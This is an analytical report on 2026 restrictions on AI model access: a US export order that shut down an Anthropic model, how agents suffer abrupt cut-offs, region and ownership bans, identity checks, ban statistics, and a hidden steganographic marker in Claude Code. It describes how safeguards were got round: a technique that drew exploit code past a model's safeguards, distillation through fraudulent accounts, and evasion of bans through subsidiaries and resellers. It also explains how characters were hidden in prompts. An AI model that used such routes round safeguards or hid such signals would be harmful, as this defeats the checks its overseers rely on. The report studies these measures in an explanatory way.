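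Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but others could repeat the tests on models that were already public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

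How far Anthropic's test results undermine the order depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says a government can restrict a model based on whether it adds to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability because nobody can take the capability back once it has spread. The results are strong evidence against the order under the first approach and nearly irrelevant under the second. But the second approach would also have covered the other models that reproduced Amazon's findings, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. The government's best answer is probably that Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, so a small failure of Fable 5's safeguards might have been the first step towards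 a much worse one. The government has not published evidence that anyone had caused the worse failure.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said it didn't need one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

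The legal objection was that using a model is not the same as receiving it, which had long been BIS's own view of remote software. The government could reply that distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs, lets foreign laboratories extract the technology anyway. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes an ordinary program's compiled form, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, count as controlled technology. That theory fits safeguards that block particular answers better than a rule that bars every foreigner from using the models. An American customer with employees in Canada raised the objection in court on June 23, a week before the department lifted the controls.

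CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that the order also hurt cyber defenders, whose work it was supposed to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. The loss of trust is likely to outlast the order, according to an essay in Lawfare, which notes that a Japanese laboratory was soon advertising a model "without the risk of export controls".

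The settlement still inconveniences programmers slightly. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### A coding job when its model disappears

An invented example shows what the shutdown could do to a user whom the order did not bar. A US citizen manages the software for a chain of dental clinics that is expanding into a second time zone, so the booking system must store appointments in universal time instead of local time. On Friday at 4 pm she gives the job to an agent running on Fable 5. The agent closes online booking, starts converting 2 million appointment records in batches, and edits the 120 program files that use them. Its last steps are to test everything and reopen booking. By 10 pm it has converted 1.2 million records and edited 70 files,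 but its next request to the model fails.

The agent runs on the company's own server and only the model is on Anthropic's side, so the edited files and converted records survive, along with the agent's record of the work if it saved one to disk. The clinics lose the reply the model was writing and its judgement about what to do next. If a batch was running at that moment, it finishes with no model to check the result.

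Seventy of the files are now written for universal time and fifty are still written for local time, so the program may not run, but ordinary version control can easily restore the 4 pm copies. The database is more dangerous because converted and unconverted appointments look alike, each just a date and an hour. If the agent tracked its progress only in its exchange with the model, someone must find that record to learn where it stopped. Converting the same batch twice would move the appointments twice, and patients would arrive at the wrong time. Meanwhile, online booking stays closed because reopening it was the last step.

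The order did not affect Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model. If the agent saved its record, the manager can switch to Opus 4.8 and have it read the history, inspect the database and continue. According to InfoQ (2026), Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process), half the price of Fable 5. Reading a history of 600,000 tokens once would cost about $3, if the model accepts an input that long. The manager's time spent checking the work will be a far larger expense. Opus 4.8 must take over a plan that another model made, and the manager may have chosen Fable 5, which Anthropic built for long agentic jobs, because she doubted that an older model could manage the job.

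Even if Opus 4.8 can't finish the conversion, it can probably do the easier and more urgent work of establishing which batches are complete, restoring a consistent version of the program and reopening booking. But the fallback may require approval. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their customer commitments, data rules and validation procedures before switching models. If the clinics had approved only Fable 5 for patient records, online booking might stay closed all weekend.

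### Immediate cut-off, grace period or last step

With an immediate cut-off, the company rejects the next request. This method is the easiest to carry out and gives a hostile user the least time, but it leaves the clinics with a half-converted database.

A one-hour grace period with a warning would let the agent finish its current batch, record its position and reopen booking. Barred users would get the same hour and warning. Fable 5 had already been public for about three days, so one more hour would have added less than 2 percent to its time online. The danger could grow by more than that, because someone who knew about the deadline might use the hour more intensively.

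The company could also finish any reply already in progress and accept no new requests. That usually takes seconds or minutes, but Fable 5 could write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, which would take about 27 minutes at an assumed 80 tokens a second. The clinics would keep the reply, but their job needed many more steps, so the database would still be half converted.

They would gain more if the company accepted no new jobs and told the model to use a few last steps on each running job to record its progress, undo whatever it could not complete, and stop. An API gate can't do this alone, because the model has to understand the job to find a safe stopping point.

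For foreign nationals, the order allowed only an immediate cut-off. It made no exception for a reply in progress, and CEPA notes that there was no warning or transition period. US citizens could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic couldn't identify them, so giving the clinics more time would also have given more time to users who needed a licence. More than four hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, long enough for the clinics' agent to tidy up if someone had told it to. But Anthropic could hardly have announced a grace period when the licence requirement already applied.

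The order left room for an automatic handover from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which was still lawful for everyone Anthropic served. The company could have redirected Fable 5 requests and notified users, as it does now when the new classifier blocks a single request. Some customers would not want an automatic switch, for the reasons Greenberg Traurig lists, so a company would do well to let them choose in advance. For the rest, a handover would have prevented much of the damage without extending anyone's access to Fable 5.

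### What users learned

Anthropic published its statement the same day. The company identified the order as an export control directive, described who was covered, said other models were unaffected, explained why it disagreed with the order and apologised to customers. The government's confidential letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, so for the first few days users relied mostly on Anthropic's account and press reports.

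The products themselves were less informative. The Claude website showed a note that Fable 5 was "currently unavailable", according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Software that called the model directly received a 404 ("not found") error, according to devtake's post for developers, *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. A misspelled model name can produce the same error. The web has a separate code, 451, for material that is unavailable for legal reasons. With a code like that and a link to the statement, the clinics' agent could have reported that retrying was pointless and that a person needed to choose another model.

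Later models raised a different problem. A model's training data ends on a certain date, so the model may wrongly deny that a later event happened. Anthropic addressed this in the system prompt of a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the prompt in August. It includes a notice with the dates of the release, the suspension, the lifting of the controls and the return of access, and it tells Claude that it knows about these events only from that notice. If a user asks, Claude should confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly", give a fair account without personal opinions, and look for newer information when it can search.

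This is a good way to use the model in enforcing a rule, because the model explains a restriction that other systems carried out. But for further detail, the notice refers users to Anthropic's June 12 statement, in which Anthropic argues that the order was a misunderstanding, so users get the government's case from the company that opposed it. Linking to the letter as well would have been fairer. The notice may also be missing from many business products, because their makers usually write their own system prompts.

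### GPT-5.6: approving customers one by one

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process that month. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened the preview to around 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

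OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo that The Information obtained and The Decoder described in *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI itself described a milder arrangement, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it had less freedom than that suggests. Lutnick had telephoned Altman to warn against going ahead without approval from more agencies, and two weeks earlier his department had shown that it could act against a model already on the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal".

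This approach spared customers the worst effects of the Fable 5 shutdown. Nobody lost work in progress, because nobody outside the preview had started using the model. OpenAI also didn't have to determine anyone's nationality, because it was admitting known companies rather than searching for barred individuals among millions of users. A short list like this should let very few barred users through, but it also excludes almost all lawful users. OpenAI objected that the process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default.

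A company left off the list had little basis for a challenge. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan called the system an improvised form of licensing, with no published criteria and no appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had a letter that named legal powers, and one of its customers could challenge those powers in court. A company left off the list might not know whether OpenAI had never proposed it or officials had rejected it.

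## Anthropic's bans by location, ownership and identity check

In June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality because it had asked only some of them for identity documents. It uses identity checks, among other methods, to enforce rules about customers' location and ownership. Anthropic wrote these rules itself, and the law did not require most of them. It enforces them mainly outside the model, by checking customers and closing accounts.

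### From places to owners

Anthropic opened Claude.ai to the public in July 2023, at first only in the United States and Britain. It has since added many countries but never mainland China, according to *Claude封号简史* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese history of the bans. The original rule concerned only location. A 2025 Anthropic help page limited Claude.ai to customers "physically located" in a supported region. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* apply the same list of regions to business customers by making the Supported Regions Policy part of the contract.

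A company can get around a rule based on location by opening an office elsewhere. A Chinese group, for example, could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and have it sign up as a Singaporean customer. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the bar to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity that companies headquartered in unsupported regions own by more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

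Anthropic's ownership threshold resembles OFAC's 50 percent rule, but OFAC blocks companies at 50 percent or more, while Anthropic's threshold is more than 50 percent. A joint venture split evenly between a Chinese and a German firm would pass Anthropic's ownership test. It could still fail the broader control test if, for example, the Chinese partner appoints the chief executive. Anthropic's announcement does not define control.

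Indirect ownership is even harder to assess. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software business in Singapore. The Chinese firm is entitled to only 36 percent of the software business's profits (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. The announcement does not specify whether to multiply the stakes or look at who has majority control at each level. Since Anthropic's concern is control, the second reading is more natural, and it would bar the software business.

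Anthropic announced its latest wording on October 8, 2026, effective November 12. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the bar now applies to any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Anthropic called this a clarification. The 2025 reference to control was broad enough to support that description, but the numerical ownership test counted only companies as owners. A founder living in Shanghai who personally owned most of a Singaporean start-up could reasonably have thought it eligible under the 2025 wording, but the new wording clearly excludes it.

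Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids customers from giving anyone else access that breaks the regional rules, or from returning through another account after a ban. Anthropic reserves the right to act on suspected violations. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the terms, the November version adds two milder responses, warning users and limiting their access, to the older list of throttling, suspension and termination.

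### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main argument is that companies controlled by an authoritarian state may be legally required to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want or where their offices are. A subsidiary could therefore use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. Anthropic also fears that rivals will distil Claude, and it says it wants American and allied companies to stay ahead.

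The compulsion argument is a good reason for an ownership rule, because a parent company in Beijing can give orders to an office in Singapore. It is a weaker reason for barring every business such a parent owns. The rule bars a majority Chinese-owned hotel chain in Portugal from using Claude for its booking system, just as it bars a majority Chinese-owned chip designer. Anthropic could answer that it can't know how a parent company will later use the work, and that separating harmless subsidiaries from risky ones would take far more investigation than checking ownership.

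In a February 2025 interview that Yuan recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies could offer AI to China through an API for work such as drug development and energy production while restricting military and other high-risk uses. Such a rule would depend on what the user asks for, so the model and its safety filters would have to do much of the enforcement. Seven months later, Anthropic instead made eligibility depend on who the customer is. One practical advantage is that a customer's ownership is a matter of record, whereas Anthropic may not be able to tell whether a request for help with fluid simulation is for a pump or a missile.

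Distillation gives Anthropic a strong motive to restrict access by ownership, but the ownership test is a poor way to prevent it. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Yuan points out that these figures are Anthropic's own. If they are right, the offenders were hiding who they were, and a rule about declared ownership would not have stopped them, because it mostly binds companies that sign up under their own names.

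An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The executive also accepted that some of the business would go to competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* doubted that the rule would have much effect in China, where companies already had capable models of their own. Later events only partly support that doubt, because Chinese models kept improving but large Chinese companies went on paying for Claude.

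### Subsidiaries, clouds and the July 2026 tightening

The Financial Times found in summer 2026 that Ant, a Chinese financial technology group, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that bought it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These arrangements broke Anthropic's terms, though Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which relays the findings, notes that they reportedly broke neither US nor Chinese law.

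The 2025 rule already covered all three, so the tightening in July was in detection. Anthropic told the newspaper that it works with partners and uses "continuous, evolving detection systems" to find and ban such accounts. It also said it was the only leading AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, including their foreign subsidiaries. By then it was checking users' computers for signs of their location, through a hidden marker in its coding tool. It was also pursuing resellers, which pass other people's requests to the model.

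The corporate accounts should have been the easiest to catch, because Ant's name is well known and company registers often show who owns a Singapore subsidiary. Personal subscriptions are much harder to catch, because an engineer who pays with a personal card looks like any other individual, and the payment doesn't show that an employer will refund it. In a cloud sale, the cloud provider signs the contract and knows the customer, so Anthropic depends on the provider to ask about ownership and pass on what it learns.

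A model could rarely tell from requests alone who owns the company sending them. Code for a payment system, for example, looks much the same whether a Singaporean bank or a subsidiary of Ant ordered it.

Anthropic may eventually be legally required to enforce similar restrictions. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns in its share-offering prospectus that the US government could restrict it from serving customers linked to China or require it to add technical controls on access. Failing to identify a subsidiary covered by the rule would then expose Anthropic to penalties, whereas for now it chiefly risks embarrassment and the harms the rule is meant to prevent.

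### The identity check, step by step

Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity in April 2026. Its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. This tells users very little about why they were asked. Two other sources give more specific reasons. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can lead to a check. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a brief online notice, reports that from July 8 Anthropic would check personal accounts where it suspected abuse or an under-age user, and that corporate and API customers were exempt.

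If the notice is right about the exemption, the identity check applies to the ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription but not to the Ant employee with a corporate account. For companies, Anthropic has to rely on ownership records and its partners.

Users who are asked to verify their identity do so through Persona, an outside company. They need an original government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a device with a camera. Persona does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. It may also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic expects the process to take less than five minutes.

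Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data and that Persona may use it only to verify users and improve its fraud prevention. In an analysts' note, *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects the check to deter hackers and make it easier to connect one person's activity across accounts. Forrester also expects Anthropic to have trouble defending its privacy promises and the fairness of its appeals, and thinks strong identity checks are excessive for simple questions. Some users may switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model themselves.

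If Persona cannot verify a user's identity because the photograph is blurred or the document has expired, the user can try again with a better picture or another document, and then ask Anthropic for help through a form. Anthropic may still ban a user whose identity Persona has verified. The grounds it lists are repeated violations of the usage policy, "account creation from an unsupported location", other breaches of the terms, and use by someone under 18.

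A banned user can appeal to Anthropic's safeguards team. In April the help page offered a form that asked for account information. By June users had to log in with the banned account to reach the form (*April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026)). The login helps confirm that the appeal comes from the account's owner, but anyone who has also lost access to the linked email address may be unable to appeal. In November some users complained that support pages kept redirecting them, or that they could not correct the document type they had selected when Persona asked for a second document.

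### Nationality, residence and control

A passport shows who its holder is and which country issued it, but not the holder's current address or who owns their employer. Four hypothetical users show how poorly nationality can match Anthropic's published rules.

| User | Passport | Position under the published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer living in New Zealand on a work visa | Russian | Eligible |
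| Tourist spending a month in Moscow | New Zealand | Barred while there |
| Student at a university in Singapore | Chinese | Eligible |
| Employee of a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, on the company's account | Singaporean | Barred through the employer |

A system that accepted or rejected people by passport would get all four wrong. A driving licence would often be better evidence because it usually comes from where the holder lived when they got it, but people move and keep old licences.

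If an account has often connected from what looks like Russia, a Russian passport makes it more likely that the user lives there and less likely that the location database is wrong. On its own, a passport is weaker evidence than it seems, because the existing location checks keep out many people in Russia but not Russians abroad. Suppose that 10 million potential users live in Russia and another 1 million are Russians living in supported countries. If 1 percent of the first group get past the location checks and 20 percent of the second group sign up, Claude has 100,000 Russian users in Russia and 200,000 abroad. Although only one in eleven of the potential users lives abroad, two thirds of the actual users do, so closing every account with a Russian passport would be wrong twice as often as right.

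These numbers are hypothetical, but the effect occurs whenever location checks work at all. As the checks block more people in an unsupported region, legitimate users make up a larger share of that region's citizens on the service. To distinguish them from the rest, Anthropic would need evidence of residence, such as a visa, a residence permit or a lease.

### Closures after Russian and Chinese passports

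In October 2026 users began reporting that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed Russian passports. *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. One came from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used Claude for work and personal projects, including through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and blocked him two days later, immediately after he uploaded his passport.

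New Zealand is a supported country, so the man was eligible on the facts he gave. Users in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents described similar experiences. According to Meduza's summary of the complaints, Anthropic also banned people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. A permit might therefore have helped them, but Anthropic has not announced such a rule.

Chinese passport holders had mixed results with identity checks. Some told Meduza's sources or posted online that they had passed. EconoTimes reported on November 13 that one subscriber's passport was accepted before Anthropic revoked access. Another said he passed a check on October 31, then faced a second review on November 12 and lost his account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports.

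All of these are users' own reports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone had caused the closures. People who lose an account also have more reason to post about it than people who pass the identity check, so the complaints can't show how often Russian passport holders fail. The Chinese cases are evidence against an automatic ban on every Chinese passport. Meduza mentions no Russian passport holder who kept access.

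The closures could have another explanation. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, and that might still apply to someone who opened an account in Moscow before emigrating. The passport might then have prompted staff to check old records. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic attributed the ban to "a large number of signals" that its automated systems had detected and its team had reviewed. If the letter is genuine and the account was closed immediately after the upload, staff had probably examined it earlier, since they could hardly have completed such a review in a moment. Neither point rules out that Anthropic gave heavy weight to nationality.

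Anthropic has confirmed the general policy. It publishes a list of supported regions, which contains no rule about citizenship, and the grounds for a ban after verification. According to Yuan, it told WIRED in June that identity verification is one of the systems it uses to prevent access from places it does not serve. It had not commented on the passport complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK published their reports at the end of October. By November 12, it had not said how many identity checks it had done or how many accounts it had closed after them.

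GitHub faced a similar problem in 2019 and told users that it did not use nationality to decide which accounts to restrict. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute with an equally short statement about how it uses the country on a passport. It could also ask for proof of residence before closing the account of someone who appears to live in a supported country.

### What the ban and appeal figures can show

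Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table also gives the totals for the previous two half-years, taken from earlier reports (Anthropic, 2026; Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals | Overturned, as share of bans |
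|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The totals cover bans for any reason, including fraud, spam and child abuse material, and Anthropic does not say what share were for regional violations. The August 2025 report mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the two later reports also mention the terms of service and the Supported Regions Policy, so some of the growth after mid-2025 may reflect a wider definition.

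Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the kinds of account it banned may have changed. The totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Neither percentage for early 2026 measures the false-positive rate, the share of all lawful users whom Anthropic wrongly bans. The 10.6 percent covers only people who appealed. Appeals should contain an unusually high proportion of mistaken bans, because a paying customer who lost a year of work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who ran 500 spam accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban. Appeals may also miss some mistakes, since a wrongly banned user may never learn about the form or may give up.

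The 0.37 percent figure would equal the share of bans that were wrong only if every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every other ban was justified. About 11 million banned accounts never produced an appeal, so the true share depends heavily on how many of those bans were mistakes. If 1 percent were, Anthropic wrongly banned about 152,000 accounts, or 1.3 percent of all the accounts it banned, including the 42,000 it restored. If the unappealed bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, the number rises to 1.2 million.

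Calculating a false-positive rate from those totals would also require the number of lawful users. If Claude had 200 million lawful accounts, an invented figure, 152,000 wrongful bans would be a rate of 0.076 percent, and 1.2 million would be 0.6 percent. Either rate could look small in a report despite the large number of people locked out.

Appeal results are also not a fully reliable sign of whether a ban was right. Yuan describes one user who recovered an account after writing only that he used it for coding, and others who waited months without an answer. Users in mainland China have circulated template letters for appeals, and at least one says a template worked. If so, some of the 42,000 restored accounts may belong to people the regional rule bars.

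Anthropic has published one error rate, but for a different purpose, detecting distillation. Yuan reports that the system Anthropic described in October wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. A programmer's agent can send 10,000 requests in a month, and a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about ten false flags. Whether the programmer loses the account depends on how many flags Anthropic requires before it acts, and on whether one kind of harmless work repeatedly triggers them.

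### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, for its planned share offering, gives a rough idea of how much barred use the company catches late. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who were violating its usage policy or commercial terms. The company said it recorded this revenue "before restricting or terminating their access" (quoted in Van Ess, 2026, *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*).

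An amended filing a week later reported total revenue of $33.242 billion for those nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The flagged customers therefore paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The true amount from rule-breaking may be higher, because the estimate covers only customers Anthropic had identified, and the company expects to revise it as detection improves.

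Yuan infers that Chinese users contributed a large part of this money. That is plausible, but the filing does not identify the customers, and the figure covers every kind of violation. The only public estimate for the ownership rule alone is the executive's "low hundreds of millions" from September 2025, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was less than a tenth of what it was a year later.

A company rule creates a different incentive from sanctions law. Strict liability makes each barred customer a legal risk from the first day, while a customer barred only by Anthropic's own rule pays the company until it notices. Still, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and warned investors that this could slow its growth. The company also warned that some customers would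 return through replacement accounts, so closing an account may stop a determined user only briefly.

Some barred users keep their original accounts. Yuan mentions a user in mainland China whose three accounts were still working in October, although Claude's memory of him recorded that he was there. The model therefore had his location stated in its context, but the systems that close accounts either did not use that information or required more evidence.

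### What a closed account costs its owner

When the US order took Fable 5 offline, customers could continue with an older Claude model. When an account is closed, its owner loses access to every Claude model at once, and the usage policy forbids them to open another account. EconoTimes described online posts dated November 11 in which some users reported interruptions to their work in Claude Code. As with the dental clinics' booking system, the program files normally survive, but here the user must continue the unfinished plan with another company's model.

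A ban puts conversations at greater risk because Anthropic stores them. One banned user wrote on X that he could still export his chat data, though he could not send new messages and his appeal failed. GitHub treated Iranian developers worse in 2019, when they could not download their private code. But even with an export, the user has no assistant that can readily continue the work.

Refunds seem inconsistent. Yuan describes a long-standing subscriber who lost his account in January 2025 and opened a second one while he appealed. Anthropic closed the second account within a minute of his paying and refunded him automatically. It then accepted his appeal over the first account and apologised, and he subscribed again with the same card. The user in New Zealand said he was charged two days before his ban but reported no refund. Companies may have larger problems, because a whole organisation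 can lose access while its billing and appeals are not coordinated, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a developer's blog post.

Users also struggle to learn what they did wrong. The letter to the user in Georgia cited the usage policy, which covers subjects from weapons and fraud to regional access, but didn't specify a clause. Another user expected to be banned for being in China, but learned that Anthropic's systems had judged him to be under 18. He complained that he could have accepted a ban for his location. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign by users, objects that people who appeal often get "a form and silence" when they need a reason and a way to regain access.

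Anthropic has some reason to be vague about its bans, since a detailed explanation could show distillers and resellers which signals to hide. But it could tell users which rule it applied without revealing the evidence. A user who learns that the ban concerns location can send a visa, and an adult mistaken for a child can send proof of age. The man in New Zealand had already sent his passport, and because Anthropic gave him no reason, he could not know what else to send.

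## The hidden location marker in Claude Code

Anthropic did not tell banned users which signals had counted against them, and for about three months in 2026 it collected one such signal in secret. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's computer. Starting with version 2.1.91, released on April 2, Claude Code made barely visible changes to the text it sent to the model when the computer's settings suggested a link to China. Developers found the code at the end of June, and Anthropic removed it within days.

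### What the marker recorded

Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the check first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Thereallo (2026), a pseudonymous web developer, then published the relevant code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, in this case the system prompt sentence that tells the model today's date. Claude Code could replace the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three near-identical characters, and could also write the date with slashes instead of dashes.

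The changes recorded whether the computer was set to the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi, whether Claude Code was connecting through a server whose domain was on a built-in list, and whether the server's name contained one of 11 terms linked to Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek". Four forms of apostrophe and two forms of date make eight combinations, one for each possible set of yes-or-no answers. The list had 147 domains, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026). They belonged to large Chinese companies, AI developers and resellers, and one entry covered every address ending in .cn, China's national domain.

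Claude Code ran these checks only when the user had replaced Anthropic's standard server address with another. Many businesses do this to send staff requests through a gateway, their own server that can log use and control spending. Resellers' customers do it too. As with a VPN, Anthropic then sees the server's network address instead of the user's, but it still receives the text, which is probably why it hid the results of the checks there.

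Anthropic's systems could read the marker, as could anyone who examined the raw characters of a request, but someone reading the prompt on a screen would almost certainly miss it. Claude Code also stored the list of domains in scrambled form, so a plain search of the program would not find the domains.

The marker carried no files, source code or precise location. On July 8 China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with the industry ministry, warned that Claude Code had a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The warning went further than the three answers, although the code that Thereallo published could also put the user's email address, unhidden, in the same block of text as the date. The Chinese security firm Antiy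 also examined the program. Its *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* is openly hostile to Anthropic's regional bans, yet it finds too little evidence to call the marker spyware and prefers the term "backdoor risk". This finding is more credible because the firm had every motive to make the stronger accusation.

### Anthropic's explanation and the release notes

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker "for a while", and would do so in the next day's release. The purpose he gave fits the design, since resellers and AI laboratories made up much of the list. The marker had already been in Claude Code for ten weeks by the time of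 the US order of June 12, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that the order may have prompted it.

Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check, according to The Decoder. A Japanese summary of those notes, *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), lists larger tool results, a setting to disable some commands, and bug fixes.

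Anthropic seems to have removed the marker just as quietly. It is uncertain which release removed it. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别"中国AI"的隐藏代码*, dates the promised release to July 1. The Chinese warning covers versions up to 2.1.196, which implies that the marker was gone in 2.1.197, but Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) dates that version to June 29, before Shihipar promised the removal. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese developers' site, doesn't mention the removal in its list of notable changes in 2.1.197 and 2.1.198, which includes a new default model and a fix for interrupted connections. A list of highlights could omit a small deletion, so this is weaker evidence than the lack of any mention in April.

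屠 points out that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings or explain why it had kept the check secret. By July 7, the company had not published its own detailed account.

### Whom the marker would flag wrongly

Users choose their computer's time zone. The check looked for the named Chinese zones, so it ignored computers set to Singapore or Perth, which keep the same time as Shanghai. But an engineer in Singapore might set her laptop to the Shanghai time zone because her clients are there. If her employer used a gateway, Claude Code would mark her requests.

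The server's name could be just as misleading. A German carmaker might route requests from Munich through a gateway that its Shanghai office runs on a .cn address. A university laboratory in Toronto that compares Claude with DeepSeek's model might have "deepseek" in its test server's name. Anthropic's rules bar neither, but the marker would link both to China. Thereallo expected the marker to affect internal gateways, research setups and routers that send requests to several companies' models, as well as resellers.

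A match with a known reseller's address is much better evidence, but it is evidence of resale, not of where the customer lives. Someone in Brazil who bought cheap access through a Chinese reseller would get the same mark as a customer in Beijing, and might not know that the seller lacked permission.

Limiting the check to people behind substitute servers probably made it more accurate. As an invented example, suppose the rules bar 1 percent of all users but 10 percent of those behind such servers, and that 60 percent of barred users and 1 percent of lawful users have their computers set to Chinese time. Then 38 percent of the users marked for their time zone would be barred if the check covered everyone, and 87 percent if it covered only those behind substitute servers. The 87 percent figure depends on how many lawful users keep Chinese time, and that share may be higher in multinational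 companies, where gateways are common. If the share were 5 percent, the figure would fall to 57 percent.

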